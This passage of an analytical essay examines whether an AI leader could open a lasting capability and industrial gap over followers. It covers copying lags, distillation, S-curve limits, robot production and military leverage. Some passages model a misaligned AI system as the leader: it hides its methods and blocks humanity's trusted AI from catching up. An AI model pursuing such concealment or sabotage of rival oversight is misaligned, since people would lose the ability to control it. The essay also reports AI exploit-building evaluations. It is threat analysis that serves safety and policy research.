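On these assumptions, *r* has to be above about 1.16 for the technology gap to feed itself, or above about 1.38 if copying removed 30% a year. So AI progress must accelerate enough for the leader to outpace copying. The chess estimate suggests a negative value. Davidson and Houlden's central value gives close to even odds, so Sytsma's five in eight is a little high but not absurd. The calculation is rough because it treats all technology as software and applies only while the gap is small.

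### Can the follower still intervene?

Sytsma also changed the model's numbers to test two policies that the follower might adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and limits its hardware, for example by restricting its access to chips and other supplies. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that the strongest version of each policy prevented by year 20.

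| Policy | With positive technology feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | under 1% | 19% |

A follower could stop most of the slower divergences even when it was already far behind, but it could stop few of those in which AI was improving itself. In those cases, cutting the leader's hardware or sales only delayed the gap, by about a year on average when the cuts were strong.

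Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best when the feedback is positive. Strong denial then prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early, compared with 12% if it acted at a fivefold gap. The results support his conclusion less well when the feedback is negative, because strong denial then worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked in 93% of cases, compared with 30% for weak denial.

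The exercise also assumes that the follower can impose these policies. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's chips only if it controlled something the leader needed, such as a key stage of chip production. In practice, the United States, which is usually counted as the leader, has imposed controls on AI chips.

### What the RAND model leaves out

Sytsma models two blocs that have no allies or neutral neighbours and do not trade goods with each other. The model therefore does not address Davidson's objection that the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow the leader, or the possibility that a follower benefits from buying the leader's products. It also leaves out wars, elections and antitrust law. Sytsma stresses that it traces incomes, which are not the same as military or political power.

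He keeps every feedback at the same strength for 20 years. He acknowledges that this is a simplification but doesn't test what happens when the strength changes. If AI found the easiest improvements first, *λ*₁ could turn from positive to negative within a few years, and a gap that had begun to widen would start to close.

He also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that the gap could still widen, though the timing could change. As long as human labour still matters, a lead in deploying AI adds less to a bloc's income.

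Sytsma's model leaves out loss of control, which is its largest omission for the comparison with colonial history. He assumes that there are two blocs of people and that each bloc's AI reliably does what its operators want, and he says his results hold only if developers can make AI that reliable. If the leader were a misaligned AI system, humanity would not be a second bloc with its own savings, factories and research programme, because the AI might already be running them.

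## Can copying keep up with faster invention?

Every prediction about an AI leader depends on how fast others can copy it. Sytsma had to guess that speed, but researchers can measure it among today's AI developers. The followers are months rather than decades behind, but they haven't got closer as the leaders have sped up.

### How far behind are today's followers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

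The four-month figure is a low estimate of the lag. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of it. Because scores are uncertain, it counted the open-weight model as level if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in points fits the longer figure better. It averaged 8 points, which is six or seven months of progress, since the best score has been rising by 14 to 16 points a year.

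Narrower tests give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months on such tasks.

Chinese models have been further behind than open-weight models as a group. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. More recent estimates come from CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and from the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two latest estimates are in Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

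| Chinese models | Measured on | Time lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | Capabilities Index | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Capabilities Index, early results | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
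| Best models, November 2026 | Not specified | could reach 9 months | Ahmed |
| Best models, December 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

The two estimates for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, differ because they come from different tests. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to short coding jobs and agentic tasks, and Kimi K3 is good at those. Kimi K3 also beat the best public American models at building web pages, which led to the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

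Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. On 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

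*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports that the performance gap has shrunk to about 3%, the smallest on record. A percentage like this is a poor measure of the gap in time or capability, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. For example, a model that gets 97% of questions right makes half as many mistakes as one that gets 94%.

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice between November 2025 and March 2026. The margins were mostly smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so for much of that time nobody could say with confidence which company was ahead.

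### What is a lag of a few months worth?

A time lag becomes a capability ratio once one knows how fast the leader's capability doubles:

capability ratio = 2 to the power of (time lag ÷ doubling time)

If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the ratio is 2. At the long-run American growth rate of 2% a year, a country had to be 35 years behind for the ratio to reach 2. The table applies the formula to three measures of AI progress.

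| Time lag | Length of task a model can do (doubles every 4 months) | Effective training compute (grows 12-fold a year) | Software efficiency (grows 3-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 6.5 months | 3.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 14 months | 11 | 18 | 3.6 |

A Chinese lag of six or seven months therefore corresponds to a ratio of between 2 and 4, depending on the measure. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the task lengths come from software work, METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and a model that can do tasks three times as long isn't necessarily three times as useful.

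The ratios also measure only the quality of a single model, not how many copies each side can run. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. Even with identical models, the American companies could run far more copies, or run them faster.

A follower may also need longer to reach the leader's current level than its lag suggests. The July score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the American frontier of early February, so it was about five months behind. But scaling01 projected that Moonshot would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, until about 23 December, 8.6 months after the launch (likely range 7 to 10.6 months). The American frontier had made the same gain in two months, while Moonshot would need more than five at its average speed. The usual measure of lag compares the follower with the leader's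 past scores, so it doesn't capture a recent jump by the leader.

### How do followers copy?

Chinese developers do much better than their computing power would suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports calculations by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. The Capabilities Index implies a similar lead. If a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points, a 16-fold increase adds 18, or about 13 months of progress at 16 points a year.

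The actual lead is about half that. The institute attributes 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk thinks copying by all routes accounts for slightly more. It compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream.

Falling costs also help followers catch up. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates that the cost of matching an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Software efficiency at the frontier improves only about threefold a year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's budget could therefore match one of the leader's models after 8 to 12 months. If its costs fell only threefold a year, it would need two and a half years.

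Published methods are the easiest thing to copy, and just knowing that something works can be enough. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also cites a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model with it, and if that took three months, the leader would have those three months to work on the next advance.

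Distillation transfers some skills much better than others. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, a model about a fifth of R1's size scored 93% on maths problems, compared with 97% for R1. On difficult science questions it scored 49%, compared with 72% for R1. Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a company reach roughly the same broad abilities with several times less compute, though the evidence is patchy.

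Distilling a model takes little data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges with Claude.

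To limit copying, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways round the defences. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. A coding agent's actions, such as the files it edits and the tests it runs, are also hard to hide from the customer whose computer it works on. Followers can check copied code by running it, so coding may be the easiest skill to distil, and it may also be the most useful one for AI research.

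Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies, but the richest companies hire the best researchers from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there, though 80,000 Hours says that more and more of China's best graduates now remain in China.

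Followers can also steal secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run the model. Nobody knows how much theft has helped them. Legal purchases are easier to trace. Chinese companies rent American chips from cloud providers abroad, and a follower that waits a few months can buy training data and practice tasks for far less than the leader paid.

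Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI points out that large companies also read the research of smaller ones and can study open-weight models in detail. It concludes that hiring and published ideas don't favour the follower much but distillation does, and that all the channels together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a repeating cycle in which the leaders jump ahead and the others then work out how they did it.

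### Models that outsiders cannot use

Most measured lags count from a model's release, but the company had the model before that. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it for a limited group on 7 April, and on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from it. If a Chinese company matches it on 23 December, as scaling01 projected, the lag would be 6.5 months from Fable 5's release, 8.6 months from the April launch and about 10 months from when Anthropic's staff could first use it.

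scaling01 suspected in July that Kimi K3 looked so strong partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back newer models while the legal position on releasing them was unclear. ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured American lead to allow for such delays, since Chinese companies seem to release their models sooner after training. That adjustment is a personal estimate, because only the companies know what they have.

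Public tests add a second bias, because developers can tune models to them. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private results may overstate the gap somewhat, because the outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly.

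Withholding a model also deprives followers of their best source of training data. If copying saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model back for another six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of training material. ChinaTalk concludes that longer safety testing before release might therefore reduce the US lead only slightly. The same delay could widen the gap if AI were speeding up its own progress, because the company could use the withheld model for research while its rivals could neither use it nor train on its outputs.

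### The dispute over whether copying speeds up

After Davidson published his essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, he and Kokotajlo argued about whether copying could keep up. Kokotajlo thinks leaks, spying and reverse engineering run at human speed. If AI made a country's progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to take its new products apart, understand them and set up their own production, and by then the products would be out of date.

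He also expects spying and leaks to nearly stop. If AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the important secrets, and no human spy could join the team. He thinks a leader could prevent leaks by its AI systems much more easily than leaks by people across an industry. Hacking would get harder too, since the leader's AI would be defending against weaker attackers.

Davidson agreed about spies but doubted they matter much, since he expects most technology to spread through sales, publications and machines built in foreign factories. He also asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying. Someone who copies starts with extra clues, such as a working product, and can use AI to study them.

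Kokotajlo and Davidson then realized that they had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had pictured a leader with superhuman AI and followers with only people, while Davidson had assumed that other countries would have powerful AI, either their own or someone else's. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil had AI as good as the leader's, their copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

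The table shows how much depends on this. In it, a follower starts six months behind a leader whose capability doubles every four months, and invention then becomes ten times faster. In the third row, AI speeds up four of the six months of copying, and people still need two months for the rest.

| What becomes ten times faster | Leader's doubling time | Follower's lag | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
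| Nothing | 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 |
| Invention and all of copying | 12 days | 18 days | 2.8 |
| Invention and two-thirds of copying | 12 days | about 10 weeks | 64 |
| Invention only | 12 days | 6 months | about 33,000 |

The last row applies only if the leader keeps up the tenfold pace for six months. The third row matters more because it is more likely and the ratio still rises more than twentyfold. Two months of human work are a small part of the lag today, but they would make up most of it once AI did the rest.

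Kokotajlo and Davidson then considered how useful a slightly older AI would be. Kokotajlo drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with several colleagues. When software progress in that scenario is 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse at research than the best people. Davidson estimated that in a takeoff that fast, a six-month lead would be worth about a millionfold difference in effective compute, or perhaps 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He agreed that a country relying on the older AI might well be unable to copy the leader's products in time.

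He still expected followers to get another chance. Software progress has to slow down eventually, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building a robot economy took years, they could use that time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap, so the leader would be far ahead in factories and weapons by the time its rivals had comparable AI. He also thinks the leader would use the months in between to slow its rivals down, for example through political manoeuvres.

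Foreign companies could also buy access to the leader's AI and use it to copy the leader's products. Davidson thinks this is likely if several AI companies compete for customers. A single company that had developed both the AI and the products would have good reason to forbid this.

Evidence from today's AI industry supports parts of both arguments. Distillation already runs at machine speed. A person who spent one minute reading each of the 151 million exchanges that ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba would need more than 1,200 working years. As Davidson would expect, Alibaba got these exchanges by using a product that Anthropic sells rather than by spying on its laboratory.

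AI can also work backwards from clues. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, and each fix revealed the flaw it repaired. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier at the time, so a follower's AI can be good enough for this kind of work.

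But the leader controls the most productive channel and has begun to restrict it. The measured lags don't show copying speeding up either. If copying had sped up by 90%, as growth in the best score on the Capabilities Index did after April 2024, the lag of open-weight models should have fallen by almost half. Instead it rose from three months to four, and the gap in points grew from 7 to 8. Most of this happened before AI did much research, and chip shortages may explain it, so it doesn't show what would happen when both sides have AI researchers. But it suggests that copying won't automatically speed up when invention does.

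### When the follower is humanity

If the leader is a misaligned AI system, most of the usual ways to copy it would disappear, because it would have no reason to publish its methods, sell access to its best abilities or let its staff change jobs. People would have to learn from whatever they could observe. Nobody has measured how fast humanity could do this, so the table is a reasoned guess at what sets the pace of each step.

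| Step | What limits people | Could AI under human control do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a new capability | Attention, and how well the leader hides it | Mostly, by testing and monitoring |
| Understanding how it works | Years of training and the speed of reading | Yes, if it is capable enough |
| Designing a copy | Number of skilled engineers | Yes, if it is capable enough |
| Building it | Factories, materials and transport | Only the planning, until robots can do the work |
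| Deciding to use it | Laws, committees and elections | Only if people hand over the decision |
| Getting everyone to use it | Budgets, habits and training | Partly, for example through automatic updates |

Understanding is the step where human limits seem hardest to remove. Training an engineer takes many years, and better teaching might shorten that, but hardly a hundredfold. Some of the leader's inventions might also be too complicated for any person to understand, however long they studied.

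People use many things they don't understand, so they wouldn't need to follow every detail of an invention to copy it. They could ask an AI they trust to study it, build a version and explain the risks. The hard part would then be deciding which AI to trust, because a test that covers only what people can check is weak evidence about a system that knows more than they do.

Institutions can move fairly quickly when they have prepared. The British and American institutes published their first assessment of Kimi K3 one week after its release. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 4% in a week. If AI progress were 100 times faster, capability would double nearly six times in that week, and the model the institutes had tested would be about 50 times weaker than the newest one by the time they published.

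The Firefox fixes illustrate the last step in the table. The developers had repaired the flaws, but users were still exposed because they didn't have the new version yet. Software companies can deliver an update to millions of people within days if they decide to. Hospitals, power companies and armies usually test changes first and often run equipment that nobody has updated for years. Some of that delay is sensible, since a hurried change can also do damage. A society could let AI systems install repairs without waiting for approval, but it would then depend on those systems being reliable.

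Humanity would have an advantage that rival states lack, because a misaligned AI would probably start out on its developer's computers, and the developer would have its weights. The developer could copy the whole system in minutes, whereas a rival country would have to steal it. But a copy would have the same goals as the original, so copying would provide more capability but no control. Distillation might have a similar problem, since a model trained on a misaligned system's answers could pick up some of its aims along with its skills.

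People would therefore need AI systems that they could control and that were close enough to the leader to be useful. Caution makes it harder to stay close. If people trust a system only after six months of testing, their best trusted AI is always at least six months old. At today's pace, the newest AI could do tasks about 2.8 times as long as the trusted one could. In a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's argument about rival states would also apply to humanity, and the trusted AI might be too weak to explain what the newest one was doing.

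## Would a widening gap go on widening, and would it confer power?

A gap that widens because the leader keeps accelerating must eventually stop widening, since no technology can accelerate forever. If the leader's growth settles at a constant rate, a follower that stays the same number of months behind keeps the same capability ratio. If the leader reaches a ceiling instead, the ratio falls back towards 1. The follower would then get another chance to catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent it.

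### Why acceleration has to end

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite on a particular date, as the simplest equations imply. Exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens as it nears a limit. Ord thinks the same could be true of faster-than-exponential growth.

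He also points out that AI can improve itself only as fast as it can build and test each successor, an interval he calls the generation time. Suppose the first successor is twice as capable as the original, the second is four times as capable as the first, and the third is eight times as capable as the second. If each takes a month to build, capability rises about two-millionfold in six months, but it is still finite on any given date. It could become infinite only if the generation time also shrank towards zero, for example from a month to half a month to a quarter, so that endlessly many successors fitted into two months. Training runs, chip manufacture and laboratory experiments take time however clever the designer is. Ord thinks the acceleration will most likely end when the generation time can't get any shorter.

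Capability has limits too, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far away such limits are in terms of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency).

| Source of progress | Room for improvement | Basis of the estimate |
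|---|---|---|
| Software | about a trillionfold | How much less computation people need to learn |
| Chip technology | about 200-fold with today's kind of chip, about a millionfold in all | The least energy that ordinary computing can use |
| Chip production on Earth | about 300,000-fold | AI's share of electricity, and the sunlight reaching Earth |
| Chip production in space | a further billionfold | All the energy the sun gives off |

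The software figure starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations. Before OpenAI had released any GPT-6 model, Forethought assumed that training one would take 100,000 times as many calculations. If each calculation were equally useful, software could improve 100,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as people. People also spend little of their time studying, and evolution did not design the brain for efficient learning. Davidson and Houlden guess that these factors leave room for another 10,000-fold to ten-billionfold improvement. The total is therefore between a billionfold and a quadrillionfold, with a trillionfold as the midpoint. Forethought calls the note rough, and the range spans a factor of a million.

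At the recent pace of about threefold a year, software would take 25 years to improve a trillionfold. Unless AI research speeds up enormously, something else will slow progress first. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a shortage of compute came up in 11 of the interviews. Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. One thought data would be the limiting factor. Cunningham and colleagues also list data as a possible bottleneck, though they cite research suggesting that better algorithms mostly make the existing data go further.

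Limited power, cooling and data centres could also delay the use of capabilities that software already makes possible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which far superhuman AI needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, while the available compute grows by about 28% a year. If the human-level system already used all the available compute, it would take about 18 years before the far superhuman one could run. But world AI computing capacity currently grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that pace the delay would be under four years.

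### A six-month lead on an S-curve

A simple example shows what a ceiling does to a gap. Suppose the leader's capability starts at 1 and rises to a million along an S-curve:

ln *C* = 13.8 / (1 + e^(−4(*t* − *m*)))

Here *C* is capability, *t* is time in years and 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. The leader's midpoint, *m*, is the date when the logarithm of its capability reaches half its maximum, which corresponds to a capability of 1,000. The 4 sets how steep the curve is, and at this value nearly all the progress happens within a year either side of the midpoint. Capability doubles every 18 days at the fastest point. The follower moves along the same curve half a year later.

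| Time relative to the leader's midpoint | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months before | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 6 months before | 5.2 | 1.3 | 4 |
| At the midpoint | 1,000 | 5.2 | 190 |
| 3 months after | 24,000 | 41 | 590 |
| 6 months after | 193,000 | 1,000 | 190 |
| 12 months after | 780,000 | 193,000 | 4 |
| 24 months after | 995,000 | 966,000 | 1.03 |

The ratio is negligible at both ends and close to 600 in the middle. It stays above 100 for about eight months and above 10 for about 14. The follower catches up completely, but it may have been helpless for much of a year. Comparing the two sides only before and after would not reveal this.

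The peak ratio is very sensitive to the lag. With the same curve, it is about 3 for a lag of one month, 29 for three months, and 37,000 for a year. A higher ceiling mainly makes the gap last longer. If the curve rose a trillionfold with the same top speed, the peak ratio would be about 870, not much higher, but the ratio would stay above 100 for about 16 months, twice as long.

The example is fairly extreme, because it fits more than 12 years of software progress at the recent rate into about two years, but it is mild compared with *AI 2027*, where Davidson estimated that a six-month lead was worth a factor of about a million. The example also assumes that neither side affects the other. Copying would shrink the gap, while a leader that sabotaged its rival's data centres could stop the rival from ever progressing along its own curve.

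### From software to factories

A ratio of 590 in software need not mean 590 times the power, because much of a country's strength lies in factories, electricity and weapons, which take longer to build than software takes to copy. Estimates of how long those would take to grow are much longer than 18 days.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the American government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast output could grow if robots did all the work and the economy put everything it could into building more machines. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. An automated economy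 could avoid this limit by building its own workers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes no new inventions and no self-improving AI, so this growth would not depend on research getting easier.

But an economy has to be automated before it can grow like this. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time, because robots and the machines that make them are scarce today. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two.

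He also says that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a six-month head start means only about 1.4 times. In the early years, electricity would take four years to double, so even a two-year head start would give the leader only about 1.4 times as much. A leader on the S-curve might therefore have hundreds of times its rival's software capability but hardly any more factories.

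Robot production is a similar case. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) supposed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and estimated how many would be produced per year by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Achievable by end of 2030 | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
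| Four-legged | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drone | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The main shortage for humanoids would be reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Existing supply would cap production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. Since billions of people do physical work, even ten million robots a year would replace only a small fraction of them by 2030. The estimates assume that human engineers run the expansion and that robots don't yet build robots, so superhuman AI might expand production faster.

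Factory construction could matter more to the balance of power than either of these. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited funding, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. If a six-month software lead let a Western country start building six months before China, but construction took two years there and eight months in China, the Western factory would open ten months after the Chinese one.

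Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility of a country losing the race to AGI but winning the race to industrial dominance. Davidson, who has worked on the industrial explosion with Rose Hadshar, divides the explosion into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally manufacturing becomes precise down to the atom. The first phase favours countries that already have many factories and skilled workers.

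### Would a short lead win a war?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it would. He argued in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, could produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He thought a lead of one to three years would then be worth as much as a lead of 20 or 30 years was before.

His example is the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He says that if AI improved itself quickly enough, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because the leader might locate that country's submarines and disable its missiles before launch.

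The Gulf War is good evidence that a gap of a few decades can decide a battle, but it is weaker evidence about a gap that has lasted only months. The coalition had spent many years building its weapons in large numbers, and its crews had trained with them. A country that was six months ahead in AI would have better designs but would still have to manufacture them. In the S-curve example, a Chinese factory begun at the leader's midpoint would open six to nine months later, when the ratio had fallen from 590 to between 190 and 20. A Western factory that took two years to build would open after the gap had disappeared.

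The leader would therefore need to use weapons that require no new factories. Hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces, which Aschenbrenner mentions, fits this condition best. Drones come next, since the world already makes 16 million a year and Ukraine's producers, which started in small workshops, reached more than two million a year. An attack on a nuclear arsenal would be much harder, because it would have to find nearly every warhead on the first attempt. A few surviving warheads might be enough to make domination not worth the retaliation.

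Kokotajlo made a similar calculation to Aschenbrenner's in the discussion of Forethought's essay. He argued that if everything moved 100 times faster, a six-month lead should equal about 50 years of ordinary military progress, enough for a country of Israel's size to beat the United States. This depends on factories, supplies and training also moving 100 times faster. If only invention does, the leader has just six months of ordinary production to turn 50 years' worth of ideas into weapons.

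### If adoption stays slow

Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, rejects the idea of a sudden shift in power. He expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, creating the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of what generative AI has achieved so far is invention and that diffusion has a long way to go.

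The military history partly supports them, since even leading armies usually took 15 to 20 years to adopt a new weapon. If AI spreads through armies and industries at that pace, a lead of a few months will end long before it gives anyone much extra power.

Binder answers that slow diffusion can only postpone an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he calls a few years' delay a rounding error. He also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled labourers, who can start work immediately, than like cars or trains, which needed roads and railways. Even if he is right about the timing, a delay of a few years could still affect who benefits, because it gives a follower only months behind enough time to get equally good AI before the factories are running.

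Slow adoption protects people less if the leader doesn't need anyone else to adopt anything. Law firms have to be persuaded to buy a new tool, but a government could order its cyber agency to use a new model the week it was released. A misaligned AI system would not need anyone to approve a purchase, though it would still need machines and people to act in the physical world.

### Which runs out first?

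Davidson hopes that a follower such as Germany could catch up after software gains end, but this could happen only if they end before the leader has built an overwhelming industrial base.

Kokotajlo accepted that followers might fully or nearly catch up if a slow industrial phase came after the software phase. Even then, he thought the follower would end up substantially worse off relative to the leader than at the start. But he expected the two phases to overlap, so that the leader would have more than half of the world's useful factories and machines by the time its rivals had comparable AI, and could then cut them off and outgrow them. Davidson agreed that a leader could do this if it passed half within six months of the end of the software phase, but he doubted that factories and machines would be doubling every three months or less so soon.

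How fast production would have to grow depends on the leader's starting share. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If output elsewhere stayed constant, the United States would have to triple its production to reach half of the world total, and doing that in six months would mean doubling every 3.8 months. Israel, Kokotajlo's extreme case, produces about half a percent and would have to double every 24 days. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the United States would go from 25% to about 32% in six months and reach half in 19 months. On these numbers, Kokotajlo's conclusion requires an industrial explosion several times faster than Binder's, starting almost at once.

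Kokotajlo recognizes that his assumption is extraordinary. He assigns a probability between 5% and 50% to a scenario in which superhuman AI hires thousands of existing laboratories, runs experiments in parallel and builds microscopic robots within three months. Davidson agreed that the probability is above 5%.

Existing companies could also slow the leader. If the leader needs ASML's chip-printing machines, ASML can refuse a bad deal, wait six months and sell to the follower instead. A shorter lead therefore gives ASML a stronger bargaining position. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thinks much of ASML's knowledge is on computers with no internet connection and in its employees' heads, and that starting again from its suppliers would take the leader many months.

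But waiting works only if a second supplier of superhuman AI eventually appears. Davidson thought the best argument against his own view was that the leader might use its temporary lead to delay rivals' development of comparable AI by years, for instance through sabotage. That would make an advantage of months permanent. Blocking rivals is also the main danger if the leader is a misaligned AI system, because people's second chance would depend on AI under their control reaching the same ceiling, and the leader would have a strong reason to prevent that.

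Even if the new factories stood in Germany, the Germans might not control them. Davidson noted that Germany could tax them. Kokotajlo compared them to the mines, railways and plantations that Europeans built in Africa, America and India, often through peaceful trade, and said that Europeans still ended up in charge. He acknowledged that decolonization followed, but would not expect anything like it after an industrial explosion. Colonial railways relied on local labour, so a new government could take them over with most of the workforce in place. If a German government seized a robot factory, the company that sold the robots might still control them.
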